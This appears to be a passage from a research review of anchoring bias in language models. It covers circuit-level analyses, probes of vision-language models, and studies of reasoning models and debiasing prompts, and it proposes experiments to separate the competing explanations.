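
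The estimate can be wrong if m responds strongly to small changes but not to large ones, or the reverse. A more careful version averages the gradient over several points between the control input and the anchored one.

Owusu and colleagues scored both components and edges. A component is an attention head or an MLP, and an edge is the connection through which one component affects another. Patching a head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes what only one receives.

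They then selected the highest-scoring components or edges as a candidate circuit. To test it, they ran the control prompt and kept the circuit's states from that run, but replaced all other states with those from the anchored run. The faithfulness of the circuit is

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] ÷ [m(all) − m(none)],

where m(all) is the value when every state comes from the control run, and m(none) is the value when every state comes from the anchored run. Suppose these are 5 and 1, and keeping the circuit gives 4. The faithfulness is then 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Protecting the circuit from the anchor has prevented three quarters of the anchor's effect on m.

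Owusu and colleagues plotted faithfulness against the share of the model kept in the circuit and measured the area under the curve. Circuits built from edges, the connections between components, scored 0.915 to 0.971 with the more careful version of the method, while circuits built from single components scored 0.361 to 0.714 across both versions. They take this as evidence that anchoring depends more on pathways between components than on a few "biased" components. They also note that edges should do better because they are finer-grained. A head may carry the anchor to one component and useful information to another, and only an edge-level circuit can separate the two.

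The area can be high even when small circuits recover nothing, because half the range it covers is circuits that keep 50% to 100% of the edges. A method that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% would still score 0.925. Random edges scored 0.25 to 0.33. A set that recovers nothing with half the edges scores 0.25, because its faithfulness must still reach 1 when it includes the whole model.

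Results for small circuits are therefore more informative. The table shows faithfulness when a circuit contains only the top 5% of edges. The last two columns use edges selected for the opposite anchor direction, or in the other version of the model (base instead of instruction-tuned, or the reverse).

| Model and anchor | Own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
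|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

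Random sets of the same size scored about 0, so in most cases a small share of the edges accounts for much of the effect. The weakest result is for low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama model, where its own circuit recovered only 41% of the effect, although the area under the curve was 0.915.

Values above 1 mean that m rose past its level in the control prompt. The largest value, 1.863, suggests that the anchor also affects connections outside the circuit in ways that oppose its pull, so protecting only the circuit overcorrects. In two low-anchor rows, a borrowed circuit recovered about twice as much as the model's own. The rankings are evidently imprecise, so a circuit of this kind shows only approximately which connections produce anchoring.

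### Shared pathways for low and high anchors

Within each model, the small circuits for low and high anchors share 66% to 71% of their edges. Two random selections of 5% of the model's edges would share only about 5%. Each circuit usually works for the other type of anchor too, although the low-anchor circuit in the instruction-tuned Qwen model recovered only 46% of the effect of high anchors.

The same heads may carry whatever number the prompt contains, which would explain this overlap whether the model then copies the number, adjusts from it or weighs it as evidence. Under selective accessibility, low and high anchors should bring up different facts, but this is also consistent with shared connections, because one connection can carry different content on different runs.

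Part of the overlap may be unrelated to the size of the anchor. The control prompt contains Xs instead of a number, so both circuits include whatever the model does when it processes any number. Comparing low-anchor prompts with high-anchor prompts would remove this shared part and show which edges respond to the value.

Circuits in the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model overlap almost as much, sharing 64% to 66% of their edges, but they are not always interchangeable. When Owusu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version's circuit in the base Qwen model, faithfulness fell from 0.917 to 0.291 for low anchors and rose from 0.998 to 1.103 for high anchors. The edges that the two circuits don't share may include the ones that matter most.

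Owusu and colleagues found that larger circuits transferred better between model versions, and that every transferred circuit had an area under the curve above 0.9. Further training therefore seems to change which connections matter most without creating an entirely new route for the anchor. This is consistent with their finding that anchors shift the estimates of instruction-tuned models more, but it doesn't explain why.

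### Where the circuits are and what they contain

The important edges in Llama are concentrated in the earlier layers, with a sharp drop after the middle, while those in Qwen begin at a different depth and extend through the middle and later layers. The profiles for low and high anchors are almost identical within each model. Huang and colleagues found an early location in a Llama model, which partly agrees with these results but does not hold for models in general.

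A study of a simpler task suggests that the difference may not be specific to anchoring. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and patched in internal states from a prompt with the two numbers swapped. In the Qwen models, one or two attention heads in the later half of the network had the greatest effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the answer became clearly visible in the main patterns of those states only after two heads in layer 24 of 36 had acted.

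In the Llama and Gemma models, the relevant information appeared earlier and was more spread out, although all six models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't imply the same internal process. If model families generally handle numbers at different depths, an anchor's depth is better evidence of the model's family than of what causes anchoring.

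*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that anchoring arises in a model's early layers. It looked for directions in models' internal states that correspond to biased judgment by comparing prompts that described past examples and mental shortcuts as reliable with prompts that called them unreliable. Adding or subtracting such a direction while the model ran, called activation steering, reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. For the group of judgment biases that includes anchoring, steering required strong changes to early layers. But because the prompts varied the advice rather than an anchor, the direction may represent how much to trust a shortcut. Steering for these biases also cut a Qwen model's performance on other benchmarks by up to 19 percentage points, which suggests that it affected more than the bias.

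Edges between attention heads and MLPs are overrepresented in the anchoring circuits. Counting both directions, they make up only 4% to 5% of all the edges that Owusu and colleagues scored, but 18% to 20% of the edges in Llama's circuits and 29% to 31% in Qwen's. Edges from one MLP to another remain rare in the circuits, at less than 1%.

The simplest copying circuit would need only attention heads to carry the number from the prompt to the output. The extra MLP edges suggest that the model does further processing. If the MLPs retrieve facts about the target, this would fit selective accessibility. But the MLPs could equally be combining the digits of the anchor, comparing its size with the options or turning the result into a letter. Owusu and colleagues do not assign them a role.

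### What lettered options rule out

Simple repetition of the number cannot fully explain anchoring in this format, but the model could still match the anchor to its option. When the model reads the option 49, an attention head could find the same number in the slot-machine sentence and mark the option as a repetition. A later head could then raise the logit of that option's letter. This process would not require facts about the target or a judgment about whether 49 is plausible.

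One result counts against such matching as a general explanation. Owusu and colleagues repeated the behavioural test with shorter lists of options. With nine options, low anchors lowered the expected value and high anchors raised it on 93% of questions in the base Qwen model and 66% in the instruction-tuned version. With two options, the figures fell to 27% and 2%.

With two options, the instruction-tuned model moved away from the anchors on average. Its expected value rose by 10.5% of the range after a low anchor and fell by 42.1% after a high one. A mechanism that always matched the anchor to its option and promoted that option should work just as well with two options as with nine. Perhaps the model treats an option that conspicuously repeats the anchor as a trap when there are few alternatives, but no experiment has tested this. The circuit analysis covers only the nine-option format,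 so it is unknown whether the same edges are responsible when the effect reverses.

If the list included 46 and 52 but not the anchor, 49, an attention head that detects exact repetitions would have no match. A model that still moved towards 46 and 52 would have to be using the size of the anchor.

### Numbers written on images

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) traced an anchor through the layers of models that read both images and text. Six such models rated the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 0 to 10. Each photograph had the words "Rate this image as X/10" printed on it, where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

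The printed number accounted for 18% to 77% of the variation in ratings, depending on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B, the most affected, gave every photograph exactly the printed rating when the number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. This is the clearest case of a model fully adopting the number, but the printed words are an instruction, which the model may have been following.

Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three of the models. "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect, while "Another person rated this X/10" was generally the weakest. The evidence account would predict the opposite, because another person's rating is a real opinion about the photograph. A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B, which suggests that at least this model uses the words around a number as well as the number.

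Shalankin trained probes for each layer of five of the models. A probe is a simple classifier or formula trained to recover a piece of information from a model's internal states. The first set identified which of the six numbers was on the photograph, and the second predicted the model's rating of the same photograph without any text.

| Model | Layer at which number recognition levels off | Layer that best predicts the rating |
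|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 34 | 34 |

In four of the five models, the number was fully readable well before the layer that best predicted the rating. Shalankin reports this gap in all five, but in the published figures for Gemma-3-4b, both layers are layer 34. When the first set of probes made mistakes, they mostly confused neighbouring numbers, such as 4 and 6. The models therefore seem to represent the printed numbers in order of size, which copying to nearby values would require.

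Detecting the anchor before the rating is settled does not establish that the model starts from the anchor and adjusts, because a model has to process a number before it can use it at all. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model relies on it. The second set of probes also predicted ratings of photographs without text, so they do not show how the printed number changed a rating. Shalankin's comparison of ratings with and without the text shows that the text shifted them, but the probes add no causal evidence about the layers. The probes also leave out Qwen3-VL-8B, because Shalankin had no access to its internal states.

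Applying the rating probes to the photographs with printed numbers would directly test for adjustment across layers. If a model rates a photograph 5 without text and 7 with "8/10" printed on it, then under adjustment the probes' values would have to start near 8, not near 5. The probes would need to be accurate enough at early layers, which is realistic for some models. In Gemma-4-E4B, the first-layer probe already explained 72% of the variation in the model's ratings.

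### From location to content

Adjustment, selective accessibility, copying and the use of evidence are accounts of what a model does with a number. Circuit studies mostly show which connections affect the output. The same connection could carry 114 as a token to repeat, as a starting point or as a clue, so finding it does not show which account is right.

Knowing where an anchor's influence travels is more useful when the explanations predict different routes. If a slot machine's 114 changes which facts about pelicans a model draws on, much of its influence should pass through the positions of the words that name the pelican. If the model copies the number, the influence can go directly from the anchor to the final position. Holding the states at "pelican" to their values from the control prompt would show how much of the influence depends on those positions, though the states there could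 contain a copy of 114 instead of facts about the bird.

The evidence account also requires the model to use information about where the number came from. Two prompts could give the same number, 114, and differ only in whether it came from a slot machine or a bird guide. Researchers could copy the model's states at the words for the source from the bird-guide prompt into the slot-machine prompt, leaving the state at the number unchanged. If the estimate then moved closer to 114, the model would be using the source to decide how much weight to give the number. If nothing changed, the researchers would first need to confirm that the two original prompts produced different estimates, because otherwise there would be no effect of the source to find.

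## Whether reasoning or considering the opposite helps

Warning people about anchoring does little to protect them. In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, neither a warning nor a prize for accuracy reduced the effect, and warnings also made no difference in the replications by Röseler and colleagues. Asking people to consider the opposite, which means thinking of reasons why the anchor may be wrong, has worked better. If it also works on language models, finding out why could help identify what causes anchoring in them.

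### Reasons against a price

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the technique on 44 car mechanics and 16 car dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each expert's workplace, said his girlfriend had dented it, and asked what it was worth and whether to repair it. He told some experts he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one, so each anchor was 500 marks outside that range.

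The experts knew the car's age and mileage and could inspect it. Half of them had to give reasons against the suggested price before making their own estimate. The suggested price influenced these experts less than the others.

Selective accessibility predicts this benefit. Considering whether the car is worth 5,000 marks brings its good points to mind, such as a sound engine. Listing reasons against that price also brings the car's bad points to mind, such as its 160,000 km mileage, so the estimate reflects both.

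Politeness could also explain the result. A mechanic may not want to insult a possible customer by valuing the car far below the customer's own figure, and being asked for objections removes that worry. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer therefore also examined whether the benefit depended on how many reasons the experts gave, since politeness would not explain such a link. But an expert who already thinks the car is worth little can probably list more reasons against 5,000 marks, and would give a lower estimate anyway.

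An earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson avoids some of these problems. People judged whether the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election was higher or lower than the last two digits of their social security number. Some then gave a reason why a Republican would win, some gave a reason why one would not, and others gave no reason. Anchoring disappeared only when the reason went against the anchor. Giving a reason that agreed with the anchor presumably took about as much thought but didn't help, so the content of the reasons mattered and not just the effort.

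In a second, more controlled study, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite are additive. Suppose a high anchor raises an estimate by 500 marks and reasons against a high price lower it by 300. If the effects add up, the same reasons would also lower the estimate by 300 marks without any anchor. Considering the opposite would then offset the anchor's influence without removing its cause.

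Considering the opposite would reduce anchoring whatever its cause. Thinking about rust and mileage would lower the estimate of someone who had started at 5,000 marks and adjusted too little, or who had taken the owner's figure as a hint. The benefit is therefore weaker evidence for selective accessibility than it first appears. Considering the opposite can also lower an estimate too far. If the car is worth 4,500 marks, an anchor of 5,000 is nearly correct, and a long list of the car's faults may make the estimate worse.

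### Fewer anchored answers from reasoning models

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so they can generate such objections without being told to. Huang and colleagues found the lowest overall rates of anchoring in the two reasoning models they tested, but GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher. Across both kinds of question, the published percentages correspond to 22 anchored questions out of 100 for Qwen3-235B, 25 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1 and 27 out of 99 for GPT-4o.

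These models also differ in size, training data and knowledge. Anchors should shift fewer of a model's estimates if it can already answer more of the questions correctly, even if it writes no reasoning. Qwen3-235B can answer with its reasoning mode on or off, so comparing the two modes would have been a better test than comparing Qwen3-235B with GPT-4o.

Huang and colleagues also had another language model check DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for explicit mentions of the anchor. They found fewer mentions on questions where the anchor had little effect. They suggest that other information gradually dilutes the anchor's influence as the model reasons.

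This is a correlation between questions, and it could arise because DeepSeek-R1 has learned more relevant facts for some questions than for others. If it can work out a quantity from those facts, it is unlikely to mention the anchor or shift its answer. If it has no such facts, it may discuss the anchor because that is the only figure available. What the model has learned would then determine both how often it mentions the anchor and how far its answer shifts, and the mentions themselves might have no effect.

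Reasoning that doesn't mention the anchor is also poor evidence that the anchor had no influence. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Kraishan cites earlier work showing that when a hint changes a reasoning model's answer, the model acknowledges the hint less than half the time. Researchers could compare repeated runs of the same question, which would keep the difficulty constant. They could also delete the sentences about the anchor from the reasoning and have the model answer from what remained.

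Models mention the anchor less often on unanchored questions. This is slight evidence against adjustment in the written reasoning, which would require a model to mention the anchor before moving away from it. The pattern fits better with a model that builds its estimate from other information.

### Bargaining with a seller who opens high

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning in simulated price negotiations. One model played the seller and another the buyer, each with its own target price, for 161 items from a set of online bargaining dialogues. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In another, they also told the buyer about this tactic. They ran 322 negotiations in each condition.

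The measure is the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its own target price and 0 if it pays a limit set 70% of the way from its target to the seller's. A fall of 0.40 means that the price the buyer paid rose by 28% of the gap between the two targets, or about $286 for an apartment with targets of $1,530 and $2,550.

| Buyer | Fall in utility when the seller opens high | Fall when the buyer also knows the tactic |
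|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, but a high opening price affected o1 no less than it affected GPT-4o unless o1 was told about the tactic. o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition, including the one in which the seller had no instruction to open high, so it was a better bargainer in general.

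QwQ's utility fell less than Qwen2.5's even without the information. This is a closer comparison because the developers built QwQ by training Qwen2.5 further, but that training may have changed more than the length of its reasoning.

A seller's opening price is also a relevant number, since it is usually evidence of what the seller will accept. Learning that the seller has inflated it is a good reason to give it less weight. It would make sense that o1 improved after it was told of the tactic if reasoning helps a model use information about where a number came from, as the evidence account allows. GPT-4o received the same information but used it much less.

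The seller chose its own opening price, so different buyers could face different anchors. Takenami and colleagues also examined 50 pairs of negotiations in which the seller opened with the same price and the buyer knew the tactic. In 35 of them, o1 agreed on a lower price than GPT-4o. When the seller opened at $2,850 for the apartment, GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950.

### Switching reasoning on and off

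Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning within each model. The experiment used 30 decision scenarios from the test by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, including anchoring. Each scenario had one version with the anchor or other biasing feature and one without. Seven models from four families each answered every version ten times.

Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for the reasoning models' reasoning, but these often had little effect on how much the models wrote. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average under all three limits. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the limits, averaging 437, 575 and 620 tokens. Only Claude and GPT-5.1 could also answer with reasoning switched off, so they provide the cleanest comparison.

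The bias score is the change in the average chosen option, divided by the largest possible change. For anchoring it averaged 0.163, a shift of about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The score was positive in all seven models, ranging from 0.11 in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in Claude without reasoning.

With the six biases combined, reasoning models showed slightly larger effects than their paired models, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.157). No model's bias reliably shrank as it wrote more. This is the best evidence so far that reasoning is not a general cure for such biases, but it is less informative about anchoring alone. Anchoring was the only bias that reliably went in the same direction as in humans, and the combined score mixes the size of that effect with the size of shifts in the opposite direction. Kraishan also found no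 significant trend for anchoring alone, but with only five scenarios the test could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Longer reasoning might also help more on questions with a factual answer. A model asked how much water avocados use can multiply the area of the orchards by the water each hectare needs. The scenarios in this test are judgments, such as how a manager should divide up a budget, that have no such calculation.

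### Prompts that ask for more thought

No published experiment appears to test a consider-the-opposite instruction by itself on models' numerical estimates. Several studies have tested related prompts, such as telling the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or to ignore the anchor.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used 12 questions from the forecasting game that Yasseri and Reher had studied. Each prompt gave a relevant fact, such as last Sunday's temperature, and a high or low prediction by a named person from the game. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times. Lou and Sun then repeated the test, adding one of four instructions: to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on the answer and correct it.

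They report the gap between the average answers after high and low predictions. The table shows the anchoring indexes calculated from these gaps, averaged over the 12 questions.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

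None of the instructions made a useful difference. Lou and Sun report that an earlier study by Nguyen (2024), which used only five financial questions, also found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the previous conversation consistently reduced anchoring.

It is reasonable to rely on an expert's forecast, so a model that thinks longer still has little reason to discard it. The result of telling models to ignore the forecast is harder to reconcile with the evidence account, since a model that followed the instruction should have had an index near 0. But the instruction also described the forecast as an expert's answer, which may have made the forecast seem more credible.

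Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-4.1 in the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues. It increased a prior score's effect on the grade the model gave a summary. When GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, reasoning raised the share it corrected from 21.6% to 36.9% if the prompt omitted the old label. If the prompt included the label, the model corrected only 22.5% with reasoning. Including the label therefore lowered the share corrected by 14 percentage points with the reasoning instruction, compared with 10 without it.

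A warning to disregard the earlier judgment worked better on messages whose original label was correct. Showing GPT-4.1 a false label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points with the basic prompt and 5.5 points with step-by-step reasoning, but did not change it with the warning. The warning did not prevent the overall fall in grades for the summary, so whether it works may depend on the task. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that the direct safeguard is to leave the old judgment out of the prompt.

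### Asking for independent criteria

The published prompt most similar to consider-the-opposite is Huang and colleagues' Anti-DP ("anti-dual-process"). It comes after the standard conversation and tells the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and to consider how it would judge the question without one. The model then writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning and gives a new answer. Unlike consider-the-opposite, Anti-DP does not ask for reasons against a particular number.

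Huang and colleagues compared Anti-DP with other methods on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of questions that met their criteria for anchoring.

| Method | Llama, comparative | Llama, incidental | Qwen, comparative | Qwen, incidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
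| Background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Request to rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| DoLa, lower layers | 36.7% | 38.9% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| DoLa, higher layers | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Anti-DP | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Anti-DP had the largest effect on comparative questions, halving the rate in Llama. The average anchoring index fell less sharply, from 0.394 to 0.305 in Llama and from 0.463 to 0.344 in Qwen, so part of the fall in the rates comes from questions that moved from just above the 0.4 cut-off to just below it.

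The request to rethink is a partial control. Like Anti-DP, it gives the model another turn and asks for a more accurate answer, but it doesn't mention reference values or criteria. It barely changed the comparative rate in Llama and raised it in Qwen, so a second attempt alone can't explain the benefit of Anti-DP. But Anti-DP also makes the model write a passage of reasoning before its new answer, so the comparison can't show whether the criteria helped or whether any passage of that length would have.

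On incidental questions, the rate under Anti-DP rose in both models. One possible reason is that the prompt mentions "any given initial reference value", which may suggest to the model that an unrelated number, such as the 114 on a slot machine, was meant as a reference value. Another is that the extra reasoning made the answers more variable, which would raise the relative error. In Llama, however, the average relative error fell slightly, from 0.270 to 0.250, even though more questions passed the cut-off.

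Adding background facts to the prompt is a rough test of whether more knowledge helps. One question asked how many pieces of plastic packaging British homes throw away, and its prompt added that the country has about 27.8 million households. Facts like this reduced the comparative rate in Qwen but raised it in Llama, and raised the incidental rate in both. The household figure could act as another anchor, and it gives no reason to reject the first one. If the control question lacked the added fact, the incidental measure would also include any change the fact itself caused.

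DoLa chooses tokens by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favouring tokens that gained probability between the two. If a model started at the anchor in early layers and adjusted away from it in later ones, DoLa should exaggerate that movement and reduce anchoring. It lowered the average index on comparative questions, from 0.463 to 0.393 at best in Qwen and from 0.394 to 0.369 in Llama. These reductions are consistent with adjustment, but they are small, and the rate for incidental anchors rose in Llama.

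Fine-tuning reduced only the incidental rates. Its effect may be larger than the table shows, because Huang and colleagues used new results only for the questions they hadn't trained on and kept the original results for the rest.

### Two anchors at once

Of the methods Lou and Sun tried, only showing GPT-4 the high and low predictions together worked. On one question, its average answer was 68.0 with neither prediction and 68.5 with both. With step-by-step reasoning and a single prediction, the average was 75.7 or 60.9, depending on which prediction the prompt contained.

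Giving the model both predictions brought its answer close to its unaided one on the eight questions where one prediction was above the unaided answer and the other below. On the other four, the answer stayed well away from the unaided one. For example, GPT-4 answered 6 on one question without a prediction, 9.0 or 11.7 with one, and 10.0 with both. On all 12 questions, the average answer with both predictions was between the averages for each prediction alone. The second number seems to have offset the first, which helps only if the right answer is between the two.

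Lou and Sun report only averages for this test, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 combined the two forecasts in each answer or copied the high one in some runs and the low one in others.

In *Variations on anchoring*, Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) studied how one numerical estimate influences the next on the same scale, and found signs that the second of two opposing anchors influences people's final estimate. So a number can act as an anchor even when people produce it themselves. The same may be true of numbers a model writes in its reasoning. Jhang found that asking models for five estimates instead of one does not always reduce bias.

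### Facts, computation or a second number

If considering the opposite reduced anchoring in a model, the reduction could have at least three causes. Suppose a model has compared the water used to grow avocados with an anchor of 10.85 billion cubic metres, and is then prompted to explain why that figure may be too high. It might write that many orchards rely mainly on rain, that avocados cover much less land than wheat, and that the total could be as low as 4 billion.

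The model's estimate might fall because of the facts about rain and land, because writing the passage gave the model more computation before it answered, or because the 4 pulled the answer down just as the 10.85 had pulled it up. To separate these causes, researchers could place different texts of equal length between the comparison and the estimate. The table shows how each text should change the anchoring index if only one cause applied.

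| Text before the estimate | Only contrary facts matter | Only extra computation matters | Only a second number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons against the anchor, with numbers | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Reasons against the anchor, without numbers | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Neutral reasoning, without numbers | No change | Falls | No change |
| The same numbers in a neutral passage | No change | Falls | Falls |
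| Reasons for the anchor, without numbers | Rises | Falls | No change |

The neutral reasoning could describe how growers pick and pack avocados, without covering water. If it helped as much as the reasons against the anchor, the content of those reasons would not matter. The benefit could then come from extra computation, or from having more text between the anchor and the answer, since attention may shift to that text. Having the model read a passage someone else wrote would help separate these two explanations, because writing its own gives the model many more passes through its layers in which to build on its earlier output.

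Asking the model for reasons in favour of the anchor corresponds to the control in Chapman and Johnson's experiment. These reasons take as much writing as reasons against the anchor, so they should weaken the anchor's effect if extra computation is what helps, but strengthen it if selective accessibility explains anchoring.

Each passage should also appear in a prompt without an anchor. If reasons for a low figure lower the estimate by 2 billion cubic metres with or without the 10.85, they offset the anchor's effect without weakening it, as the additive result in people suggests. If they lower it much more when the anchor is present, they must be reducing the anchor's influence. The unanchored answers also show whether the reasons move the estimate back towards the model's usual answer. If that answer is 50, reasons why 10.85 is too high would push the estimate further from it.

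Researchers would have to measure the length of the reasoning instead of relying on the limit they request, as Kraishan's token counts show. They would also need more than a handful of questions. With five, even a reduction on every question gives p = 0.063 in a test that counts only the direction of each change.

An instruction to explain why 10.85 may be wrong also repeats the anchor, and the model may repeat it several more times in its reasons. This repetition could make the model more likely to copy the anchor while the new facts reduce the anchor's influence, so the net effect might be close to zero.

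Kraishan's experiment comes closest to testing whether repeating an anchor strengthens copying. Kraishan added a line instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell slightly on all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the original effect (p = 0.057), although it should have increased if repetition strengthens copying. However, the models restated other numbers along with the anchor, and those could have competed with it. They also answered by choosing a numbered option, so copying the anchor would not have produced an answer directly.

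A cleaner test would compare two versions of the consider-the-opposite prompt, both with an open-ended answer. One would ask why "10.85 billion" may be too high, and the other why "that figure" may be too high. Both would tell the model not to write any numbers in its reasons. The copying account predicts more answers of exactly 10.85 when the prompt repeats the number. The other accounts give little reason to expect a difference, because both versions ask for the same objections to the same figure.
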